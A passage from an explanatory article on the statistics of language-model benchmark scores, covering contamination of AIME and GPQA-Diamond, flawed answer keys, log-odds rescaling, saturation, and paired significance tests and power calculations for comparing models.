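| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.00 |
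| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the differences is significant or exceeds 3 points. This is good evidence against large exaggerations, such as a developer reporting a majority-vote score as pass@1.

The comparison with Epoch AI's scores is weaker evidence against small differences than against large ones. With these standard errors, a published score had to be about 4 to 6 points away from Epoch AI's for the test to flag it. The standard errors also appear to include noise from question sampling, which is irrelevant here because both sides used the same 198 questions. Noise from answer sampling alone would be about half a point after 16 runs. But the test doesn't account for noise in the developers' own scores, which could be two points or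 more if they ran the benchmark only once.

Mistral's figure came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. Among the other seven models, six have published scores higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. That could easily be chance. If it is a real bias shared by all developers, it largely cancels in comparisons between two developers' figures, but not in comparisons between a developer's figure for a new model and an independent figure for an old one.

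### How questions reach the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It also biases scores, because a model that has memorized an answer will usually give it on every run. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes contamination from extensive practice on similar questions, which can also turn a reasoning test into a test of familiar patterns. Past AIME papers go back to 1983, so a model, like a human contestant, can practice extensively without seeing the problems it will be tested on.

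AIME problems and solutions appear online soon after each contest, and researchers collect them into training sets. *Seirênes* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, used two public collections, OpenR1-Math and DAPO-Math-17K. It warns that AIME 2024 may overlap with these collections' sources, which include NuminaMath 1.5, a larger collection with material from AIME and its qualifying contests. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly choosing the settings or version that scores best.

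GPQA-Diamond has leaked as well. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that its model's training data contained paraphrased GPQA questions, including Diamond ones, in English and German. Outsiders found them after the developers published the data. GPQA has no training portion, but the website that hosts it labels the whole test set "train" by default, so it is easy to train on it by mistake.

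The developers then checked how the model's scores had changed during training. GPQA-Diamond had risen gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the data, and scores on other benchmarks had risen by similar amounts. The developers could not have detected the leak from the score, and they withdrew their GPQA results.

A common safeguard is to search the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test. *CHIMERA* (2026), which presents a set of artificial training problems, found no string of 8 or 13 words shared between its problems and GPQA-Diamond. This rules out direct copying, but paraphrases and translations can pass the same check. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model research, describes experiments in which altered copies raised scores almost as much as unaltered ones.

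### Old contests against new ones

MathArena avoids most of this problem by testing models on new contests. Balunovic and colleagues usually run the tests within hours or days of a contest, before a developer could realistically train on the problems. They use each developer's recommended settings, and their leaderboard marks any model released after the contest.

Balunovic and colleagues also used the new contests to check the old ones. A model that scores higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025 may have seen the 2024 problems, or the 2024 exam may have been easier. To distinguish these explanations, they matched human scores at the same percentile in both years. If the top 10% of contestants scored a little higher in 2024, a model at that level should too.

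Most models scored 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, exceeded the prediction by nearly 60%. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that contamination has inflated most leading models' scores on AIME 2024. They count tuning or selecting models by their benchmark scores as contamination, as well as training on the problems.

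The comparison assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and people equally. If the 2024 exam happened to contain more problems that suit language models, nearly every model would score too high on it even without a leak. Agreement among many models is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than it looks, since they all answered the same 60 problems. The result for QwQ-32B-Preview is harder to explain this way, because the other models took the same two exams and showed much smaller differences.

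Some training gains on AIME 2024 also failed to carry over to AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had further trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but lost 0.9 on AIME 2025, while Oat-Zero gained 7.3 and 0.1 points on the same exams. The 2025 problems were harder for these models, so a smaller gain was likely, but the lack of any real gain suggests that the training suited the 2024 exam in particular.

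A lower score on a new exam does not prove contamination. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a model that scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems but only 36.7% of the new ones. When it did finish, its answers were correct 90.3% of the time on the older problems and every time on the new ones. The paper attributes the drop to harder problems rather than to memorized answers to the older ones. But a model may finish sooner on a problem it has seen before, so the finishing rates don't rule out contamination.

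New contests can also include problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems on the web. Most of the eight were easy, and the models would probably have solved them anyway, so the researchers expect little effect on the results.

Contamination can't explain the largest gains. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o scored 11.7% and o1 scored 81.7%, and OpenAI had released both models before the contest. The training method in *Seirênes* produced a smaller gain, raising Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 5.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2026, which was held more than a year after that model's release.

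### Tests for memorised questions

Evaluators can also check for memorization directly with a partial-prompt test, in which they give the model the beginning of a problem and see whether it can write the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites an earlier study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them exactly. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) says that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problems from memory, but this may be a mistaken reference to the MATH-500 result.

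Anand tested the method itself on seven models, using AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 as controls. Given 60% of each problem, the models completed none exactly. Given 80%, they completed 8.6% exactly, and 6.2% on AIME 2026, which was held after all seven were released. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", so a model can guess the last few words without having seen the problem.

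The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek built two of the seven models by training Qwen2.5-Math models further. These two completed only 1.2% and 2.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly, although the earlier study had found heavy memorisation in the 7-billion-parameter starting model. Anand suggests, without claiming proof, that the extra training may have erased the exact wording but kept some of the benefit of having seen the problems. Anand therefore advises treating a negative result as weak evidence against contamination.

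*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a different test, CoDeC, which measures how a model's confidence changes when the prompt includes extra examples. The examples usually raise confidence on unfamiliar text and lower it on memorised text. The test needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't run it if the developer keeps them private.

### Models with different cut-off dates

A model's training cut-off is the date its training data ends. If a contest falls between two generations' cut-off dates, only the newer model could have trained on its problems. Suppose two equally able models can each solve 24 of 30 problems, but the newer one has also memorised three of the other six. It scores 90% against the older model's 80%, and the ten-point gap comes entirely from memorisation.

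Contamination can also hide a real gap. Suppose the newer model can solve 27 of 30 problems by reasoning, while the older one can solve 24 and has memorised the answers to three more. Both score 90%, so the scores don't show the improvement. This could happen if the developer removed test questions from the newer model's training data but not from the older one's.

How much a leak raises a score depends on which questions leak. In the earlier thirty-question example, the model solved 24 questions 99% of the time, four half the time and two almost never. If six of the easy questions leaked and the model then always solved them, its score would rise by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 13.3 if the six hardest leaked. On a test with long-tailed difficulty, a few leaked hard questions can therefore raise a score by more than the difference between two model generations.

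According to *Seirênes*, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in September 2024 and two newer Qwen3 models in August 2025. AIME 2025 took place between those dates, so only the newer models could have trained on its questions. AIME 2026 took place after all three releases, so it gives a fairer comparison.

GPQA-Diamond has had only one edition, and its questions have been public since 2023. Nordfors could not rule out that newer and larger models have had more exposure to them. If they have, that exposure could explain part of a newer model's lead on this test, and there is no later edition to check it against.

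## What happens to scores near the maximum

A model that answered every GPQA-Diamond question correctly would probably still score less than 100%, because some of the official answers appear to be wrong. A flawed question is one whose official answer is wrong or that has no single defensible answer. If a share f of the questions are flawed and a model never gives the official answer to any of them, it can score at most 1 − f. This maximum would be 97% with six flawed questions out of 198, and 95% with ten.

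On AIME, one wrong official answer would lower the maximum to 96.7%. Such errors are probably rare, since thousands of students attempt each problem and would dispute a wrong answer.

### Errors that look like difficulty

In benchmark results, a question with a wrong official answer looks like a very hard one, because even the best models fail it. If GPQA-Diamond had six flawed questions and every model failed all six, they would account for a tenth of the errors of a model that scores 70%, three-tenths at 90%, six-tenths at 95% and all of them at 97%. Some of the apparent long tail of difficulty is therefore error in the test, which makes up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

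Flawed questions can also change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the test was revised and second from the top afterwards, presumably because the models' scores were so close that a few questions decided the order.

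Truong and colleagues look for flawed questions by comparing models' answers. Models with higher total scores should answer a sound question correctly more often, so if they do so less often, a human expert reviews the question. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged this way had evident flaws.

The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability. GPQA-Diamond covers three sciences, so a sound biology question could look suspicious just because the models with the highest overall scores are weaker in biology.

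*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses a more elaborate version. It takes the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks and fits two curves to each question. One curve assumes that a sufficiently strong model always gives the official answer, and the other assumes that it never does. If the second curve fits better, the question is suspect. This separates most questions with wrong official answers from those that are merely hard, because stronger models do better on hard but sound questions and worse on questions whose official answer is wrong.

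After reading other models' arguments for and against each official answer, GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judged that 95% of the 200 questions that looked most suspicious had wrong official answers. The figure therefore depends on GPT-5.4's accuracy. The method also needs some models strong enough to solve the hard questions. If every model fails a question, the results cannot show whether it is flawed or just too hard.

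### How many GPQA-Diamond questions are flawed

A post on NYU's website by one of GPQA's creators estimates that up to 26% of the questions collected for the benchmark could be flawed. In the original checks, experts gave the official answer 65% of the time, a figure the post applies to the extended set of all collected questions, not the main set. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert described having made a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the rate to 65 + 0.25 × 35, or about 74%.

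Diamond should have fewer flawed questions because of its selection rule, though the post confirms that a question could also get in if one expert was right and the other had made a clear mistake. A flawed question could pass only if at least one expert agreed with the wrong answer, through luck or a shared misconception. The post estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, and its guess is near the top of that range.

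A rough calculation supports the guess, but the result depends heavily on how often experts match the official answers to flawed questions. Suppose 26% of the collected questions were flawed, and experts matched their official answers a quarter of the time, by blind guessing. To reach 65% overall, experts must have answered 79% of the sound questions correctly. Two experts would then both match the official answer on sound questions making up 0.74 × 0.79², or 46%, of the collection, and on flawed questions making up 0.26 × 0.25², or 1.6%. Flawed questions would therefore be 3.4% of those that passed, or about seven in 198. If experts shared the writers' misconceptions and matched half of the flawed answers, the same arithmetic would give 15%.

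Two audits from 2026 examined the questions. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 GPQA-Diamond questions in their data, or 3.6%. Checking GPQA's official answers takes specialist knowledge, so they treat those answers as correct and call all six false positives. On these questions, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to attract people without the right expertise, so a sound question could easily produce this pattern.

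The six questions are therefore suspect, and only one ranks among the 200 most suspicious across all seven benchmarks. Some would be easier to check than others. One asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in two stars, which an astronomer could calculate. Another asks which problems with genetic data most often cause errors that are hard to spot, and experts might reasonably disagree about that.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) checked some questions by hand in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, a paper mainly about stopping models before they finish reasoning. They listed four GPQA-Diamond questions that might distort their results and examined three. They found independent support for one official answer being wrong. Another question was ambiguous, and the third had a wrong option printed twice, which doesn't make its official answer wrong. This puts the share of flawed questions at about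 1% or more, because they examined only questions that already looked suspicious and others may also be flawed.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), an independent researcher's audit, gives a much higher defect rate of 26% or more, which it attributes to factual errors, missing parameters and transcription mistakes. At 26%, about 51 questions would be flawed. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard corresponds to about seven wrong answers, so the model would have had to give the official answer to at least 44 of those 51. Random guessing would match only about 13. Most of the alleged defects are therefore probably either not real or too minor to hide the intended answer.

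GPT-6 Astra's score also means that the model can be right and the official answer wrong on at most about seven questions. Together with the hand checks, this suggests that a strong model unfairly loses marks on between 1% and 4% of GPQA-Diamond questions. The total share of flawed questions could be higher if models sometimes give the same wrong answer as the answer key.

### When models agree on another answer

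Wang, Xue and colleagues warn that an official answer is not necessarily wrong just because several strong models agree on a different one. On each of two GPQA-Diamond questions, all seven of their models chose the same option instead of the official answer. But models can share a gap in knowledge or misread a question in the same way. Developers train them on much of the same text, so their answers are not independent.

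*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, shows how often such agreement misleads. The audit selected questions on which at least half of the models chose the same unofficial answer. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these questions against authoritative sources.

| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer correct | 653 | 65.4% |
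| Official answer wrong, models' answer right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

The official answer was right almost three times as often as the models' most common answer. The proportion may differ on GPQA-Diamond, where the models are stronger relative to the questions. In Land and Bikel's study, disagreement among the ten strongest models was a better sign of a wrong answer than disagreement among all the models, but someone still has to check the question.

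### When a model matches a wrong answer

A model can also score above the supposed maximum, sometimes without cheating, by matching official answers that are wrong. The NYU post describes a physics question with a misused term and an error in a formula. One expert noticed the wrong wording, but the creators had already finished their only round of revision. A physicist later told them that the intended option was still recognisable because only that option met certain general conditions.

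In other cases, the model may share the question writer's misconception or have learned which mistakes question writers tend to make. The post argues that gains beyond the attainable maximum increasingly reflect this second skill, which may be useful but is different from answering science questions correctly.

The model may also have seen the answers in training. Land and Bikel found a possible case among reward models, which developers use to grade other models' responses. On questions that ask which response is best, one reward model agreed with 78% of the official answers that their method had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider this consistent with contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, but don't treat it as proof.

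The same check could work on GPQA-Diamond if experts confirmed which answers in the key are wrong. On six such questions, a model that guessed blindly would match five or more of the wrong answers 0.5% of the time, and one that worked out the right answers would match none. A high match rate would be a reason to search the training data for the questions.

### Percentage points, errors and log-odds

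A gain of a few points near the top of the scale can eliminate a large share of the remaining errors. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the error rate, from 10% to 5%. A rise from 50% to 75% also halves the error rate, but it is a gain of 25 points rather than 5.

Log-odds are another way to express a score S. The odds of a correct answer are S / (1 − S), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 95% has log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94.

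| Rise in score | Percentage points | Fall in error rate | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 50% | 1.10 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 95% to 97% | 2 | 40% | 0.53 |
| 97% to 99% | 2 | 67% | 1.12 |

The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. The rise from 50% to 75% is the largest in the table in percentage points, but it is slightly smaller than the rise from 97% to 99% in log-odds.

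The best scale depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who has to find and correct a model's mistakes cares about the error rate, because halving it halves the number of corrections. Log-odds are more useful for studying ability, because under the one-parameter formula a gain in log-odds would equal the gain in ability if every question were equally difficult and guessing were impossible.

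Because real questions differ in difficulty, log-odds can also understate progress. In the earlier thirty-question example, one extra unit of ability raised the score from 85.9% to 89.6%, a gain of only 0.35 in log-odds. No formula applied to the total score can recover the missing 0.65, because the total doesn't show how many questions were informative.

If a model never gives the official answer to a flawed question, its score on the sound questions is S / (1 − f), where S is its overall score and f is the fraction of questions that are flawed. The table shows the error rate on the sound questions for two separate two-point gains.

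| Flawed share | Attainable maximum | Score rises from 93% to 95% | Score rises from 95% to 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 7.0% to 5.0% | 5.0% to 3.0% |
| 3% | 97% | 4.1% to 2.1% | 2.1% to 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 2.1% to 0% | Above the maximum |

The rise from 93% to 95% removes 29% of the avoidable errors if no questions are flawed, half of them if 3% are, and all of them if 5% are. Nobody knows the flawed share of GPQA-Diamond to within two points, so there is no way to tell which figure is right. A claim that a new model "halved the errors" at this level therefore depends as much on how many questions are flawed as on the model.

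Flawed questions distort percentage-point gaps much less. If 5% of the questions are flawed, a two-point gain on the full set is a gain of 2.1 points on the sound ones. When Wang, Xue and colleagues compared two ways of getting an answer from unfinished reasoning, the average gap on GPQA-Diamond was 9.2 points with all the questions and 9.4 without the four suspect ones.

### Does rescaling reveal hidden progress?

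When a model's score rises from 95% to 97%, the odds of a correct answer rise by 70%, from 19 to 1 to about 32 to 1. A developer could therefore argue that the improvement is bigger than it looks in percentage points. The odds are a fair way to describe the two scores, but using them doesn't make the difference between the scores any more certain.

To see why, treat the two scores as single runs on separate sets of 198 questions. The standard error of a score is √(S(1 − S) / n). Near a given score, a small change in S produces a change in log-odds that is 1 / (S(1 − S)) times as large, so the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

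SE = 1 / √(n × S × (1 − S))

On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.33 for a score of 95% and 0.42 for 97%. The standard error of the gap in log-odds is √(0.33² + 0.42²), or about 0.53.

| Scale | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.0 | 1.97 | 1.02 |
| Log-odds | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.01 |

The gap is about one standard error on both the raw and log-odds scales, because rescaling stretches the noise along with the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large almost a third of the time. The 95% interval for the change in log-odds runs from about −0.5 to 1.6, so the new model's odds of a correct answer could be anywhere from 40% lower than the old model's to almost five times as high.

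Log-odds also give a lot of weight to the last few questions. A rise from 196 to 197 correct answers out of 198 adds 0.70 to the log-odds. That one question, which could be a lucky guess or a match with a wrong official answer, adds more than the four questions between 95% and 97%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the scale can't be used for it.

Rescaling is still useful once a gap is well established. If two models scored 95% and 97% on 20,000 questions, the gap probably wouldn't be due to chance, and "40% fewer errors" would describe it better than "two percentage points". With 198 questions, the developer first has to show that the gap isn't due to chance.

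### Guessing among four options

Some of a model's correct answers on GPQA-Diamond may be lucky guesses. The standard correction assumes that the model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share K of the answers, its expected score is K + (1 − K) / 4, so

K = (S − 0.25) / 0.75

If a model guesses at random among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer to a GPQA-Diamond question, a score of 95% means that it knows 93.3% of the answers, and a score of 97% means that it knows 96%. Correcting for guessing makes every error rate a third larger, so the ratio between two error rates stays the same. An improvement from 95% to 97% still removes 40% of the errors, and the gain in log-odds rises only from 0.53 to 0.54.

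The correction matters far more for weak models. Under this assumption, when a score rises from 30% to 35%, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing doubles from 6.7% to 13.3%.

The corrected figure is only a rough estimate of what a model knows, because models rarely guess at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, while one misled by a well-designed wrong option does worse than 25%. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) also found cues in the answer options of multiple-choice tests that let a model guess correctly without knowing the subject.

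On flawed questions, a strong model can score lower than a weak one that guesses. Suppose six official answers are wrong and the right answers are among the other options. A weak model that guesses blindly matches 1.5 of the six official answers on average, while a strong model that works out the right answers matches none. This difference of almost 0.8 percentage points is enough to hide the strong model's lead if it gets only one more question right on the rest of the test.

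### How a benchmark saturates

Scores flatten near the maximum even if models keep improving at the same pace. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions are flawed, the rest are equally difficult, and each model generation adds one unit of ability under the one-parameter formula.

| Generation | Score | Gain over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | |
| 2 | 70.9% | 22.4 points |
| 3 | 85.4% | 14.5 points |
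| 4 | 92.4% | 7.0 points |
| 5 | 95.3% | 2.9 points |
| 6 | 96.4% | 1.1 points |

On a 198-question test, the last gain is well below 2.0 points, the standard error of the gap between two single runs on separate sets of questions, and the benchmark is saturated by then.

GPQA-Diamond's leaderboards look much like the bottom of this table. On Artificial Analysis's list, GPT-6 Astra in first place leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in third by only one point, or two questions. The top three on Vals AI's list, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, are within 0.75 points of each other. Differences this small could come from a few flawed questions or lucky answers.

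*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines 60 benchmarks and finds that nearly half are saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. Benchmarks with hidden questions saturated as readily as public ones, which suggests that leaked answers are not the main cause. Benchmarks that experts put together took longer to saturate than those written by crowdworkers.

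## Testing a gap between two models on the same questions

Suppose one model answers 184 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly and its successor answers 190. The usual 95% confidence intervals are 89.4% to 96.5% for the older model and 93.2% to 98.7% for the newer one. Because these intervals overlap, many readers would attribute the three-point gap to chance.

The overlap doesn't show whether the newer model is better, because it depends only on the two totals. The newer model may have solved every question the older one did, plus six more. If the models were equally good, a result that one-sided would occur only 3% of the time. But the models may have failed entirely different questions, and then a split at least as uneven would occur by chance 29% of the time. To tell these cases apart, we need a paired comparison, which looks at both models' results on each question.

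### How pairing removes shared difficulty

When a test happens to contain many hard questions, both models score lower. Each model's error bar includes this variation in difficulty, but most of it cancels when we subtract one score from the other.

Let dᵢ be the newer model's result on question i minus the older model's result, and let D be the average of these differences, which is the score gap. The paired standard error is

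SE(gap) = √((d₁ − D)² + (d₂ − D)² + ... + (dₙ − D)²) / n

A question that both models solve or both fail has a difference of zero, however hard it is. The same standard error follows from the separate standard errors of the two scores and the correlation r between the models' results:

SE(gap)² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

Comparing separate error bars leaves out the last term. The term is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which Miller expects even of unrelated models.

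Now take a closer pair of models, with 184 and 188 correct answers on GPQA-Diamond.

| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 180 | 4 |
| Older model wrong | 8 | 6 |

The gap is four questions, or 2.0 percentage points. The two models' results have a correlation of 0.48, so pairing them by question reduces the standard error of the gap from 2.4 points to 1.7. An unpaired comparison would need almost twice as many questions to reach the same precision.

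Pairing has similar benefits in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open models on four benchmarks and found that an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) tested language models on 80 shared items and found that pairing reduced the smallest reliably detectable gap by 41%.

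Pairing can also widen the error bar. If the two models never failed the same question, their scores would be slightly negatively correlated and the paired standard error would be 2.5 points. The wider error bar would be correct, because the models would have different strengths and their gap would depend more on the choice of questions.

Pairing requires each model's result on each question, not just leaderboard scores. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of statistical methods for evaluations, describes the adoption of these methods as uneven.

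### The exact test on discordant questions

Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal approximation makes paired intervals too narrow on small tests, as it does for single scores. They recommend a Bayesian method that estimates both models' success rates and the correlation between their results.

A simpler option is the exact version of McNemar's 1947 test, which uses only the discordant questions, those that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't. If the models are equally good, each discordant question is equally likely to favour either one. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) defines the test's p-value as the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

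In the example, the 12 discordant questions split 4 to 8. Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 possible sequences, and 794 of them contain four heads or fewer. Another 794 contain four tails or fewer, so

p = (794 + 794) / 4,096 = 0.39

Two equally good models would therefore produce a split this uneven in about two out of five comparisons. The p-value depends on how many questions both models fail as well as on their total scores. The next table shows this for the same scores of 184 and 188.

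| Only the older model right | Only the newer model right | Both wrong | Standard error of the gap | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 1.0 points | 0.13 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 1.7 points | 0.39 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 2.5 points | 0.54 |

A four-question gap isn't significant even in the most favourable case, where every discordant question favours the same model. Five such questions give p = 2/32, or 0.063, and six give p = 2/64, or 0.031. With one run per model, the smallest significant gap is therefore six questions, and it rises if any discordant question favours the other model.

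| Discordant questions that favour the lower-scoring model | Smallest significant gap | On AIME | On GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 questions | 20.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 7 questions | 23.3 points | 3.5 points |
| 2 | 8 questions | 26.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 9 questions | 30.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 10 questions | 33.3 points | 5.1 points |

*PriorProof* (2026), for example, compares its measure of how novel a mathematical proof's techniques are with the best language-model method on 76 pairs. Only the measure was right on 8 pairs, and only the language-model method was right on 15. The language-model method therefore scored more than nine points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

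The six-question minimum is a serious problem near the top of the scale. If an older model solves 25 of the 30 AIME problems in a single run, its successor can gain at most five, so even a perfect score would not be a significant improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, the older model must likewise have missed at least six questions that its successor can get right. If six questions are flawed and neither model ever matches their official answers, no successor can significantly beat a score above 186 out of 198, or 93.9%.

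The exact test is also slightly conservative. Kotawala simulated comparisons on 500 questions, with the true gaps set to sizes that the standard approximation should detect 80% of the time. The exact test detected them in a median of 76% of trials, compared with 79% for the ordinary version of McNemar's test. That small loss of sensitivity seems acceptable because the exact test remains valid on 30 questions.

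### Finding smaller gaps with repeated runs

Repeated runs can detect partial improvements that a single run can't measure. Suppose a newer model raises the success rate on six AIME problems from 75% to 100% and matches the older model on the other 24. The true gap is 6 × 0.25 / 30, or 5 points. One run of each model would typically show a gap of one or two problems, far below the six the exact test needs.

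Now suppose many runs have measured those success rates accurately. If the models were equally good, swapping their results on any problem would make no systematic difference. The results on the six problems where they differ can be swapped in 2⁶, or 64, ways, and only two of these produce a gap as large as the observed one in either direction. The p-value is again 2/64, or 0.031, but for a gap of 5 points instead of 20. The test still needs at least six such problems to reach p < 0.05.

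Sixteen runs of AIME produce 480 answers to 30 questions. Miller warns that treating these as answers to 480 different questions gives the wrong standard error, because answers to the same question are correlated. An evaluator should first average each model's results on each question, then apply the paired formula to the differences between the two models' averages.

How much repeated runs help depends on how much of the gap's noise comes from answers rather than questions. Wang measured both kinds on many benchmarks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. One result is a rule of thumb for single runs:

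SE(gap) ≈ SE(one model's score)

When both models score about 95%, the estimated standard error of the gap between them is 4.0 points on AIME and 1.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. Without pairing the results by question, it would be about 1.4 times as large.

Wang also found that answer-sampling noise usually exceeds question-sampling noise in a paired comparison. This is probably because developers train models in similar ways on similar data, so the same questions are hard for models of similar overall ability. Pairing removes much of the question-sampling noise but none of the answer-sampling noise, because the two models' answers are sampled independently.

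On MATH-500, the standard error from question sampling was typically less than half the standard error from answer sampling. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was only about one-sixth as large.

Wang uses HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, to show the effect of combining pairing with repeated runs, assuming models that score about 50%.

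| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone reduces the necessary gap by about a quarter, but using both reduces it by more than 60%. Each removes a different part of the noise, so with only one of them, the remaining part still limits the precision.

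Averaging also helped in the SWE-bench comparison. With one answer per question, the gap between the two versions was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. When Wang averaged the results over five consecutive stages of training, the gap was 3.5 standard errors. If all the noise came from answers and the gap stayed the same, five times as many answers would multiply the ratio of the gap to its standard error by √5, or about 2.2, close to the observed increase.

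The rule of thumb underestimates the paired standard error for models that score close to chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Leading models score far above chance on GPQA-Diamond, but Sun, Yu and colleagues found that weaker models beat stronger ones on individual questions much more often there than on AIME. Question-sampling noise may therefore make up a larger share of the total noise on GPQA-Diamond than on Wang's benchmarks, which would make repeated runs less useful.

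### Power and the minimum detectable difference

The tests so far apply to results that an evaluator already has. Before running a benchmark, it helps to know how small a true gap it could detect. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a true gap of a given size exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that the test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%.

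Miller's formula for the minimum detectable difference δ is

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and k the number of runs per model. The term ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' success rates. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's average answer variance, p(1 − p). The value 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Solving for n gives the number of questions needed to detect a gap of δ:

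n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k) / δ²

Miller applies the first formula to a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Miller assumes that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Under these assumptions, the minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run and 7.5 points with ten.

The example makes a small error in setting ω² to 1/9, since those assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. That advice comes from a calculation that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, but the correct number under the stated assumptions is 727.

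An even spread of success rates is unrealistic for leading models, which solve most questions nearly every time. The next table instead uses Wang's findings. It assumes that the paired standard error for single runs equals that of one score, and that question-sampling noise in the gap is half as large as answer-sampling noise. Because variances add, question sampling then contributes a fifth of the total variance. If S is the average of the two models' scores, the formula becomes

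δ = 2.80 × √(S(1 − S) × (0.2 + 0.8/k) / n)

| Questions | Average score | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 15.3 points | 9.7 points | 7.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 30 | 95% | 11.1 points | 7.1 points | 5.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 198 | 90% | 6.0 points | 3.8 points | 3.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 198 | 95% | 4.3 points | 2.7 points | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

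The single-run figures for AIME are too optimistic because they rely on the normal approximation. In the exact test, no gap below 20 points is significant. If two scores average 95%, they can be at most 10 points apart (90% and 100%), so the gap can't reach even the optimistic figure.

With many runs, the smallest detectable gap depends heavily on how much of the variance is assumed to come from question sampling. If that share were half instead of a fifth, the smallest gap detectable with 16 runs of GPQA-Diamond, at scores near 95%, would rise from 2.2 points to 3.2.

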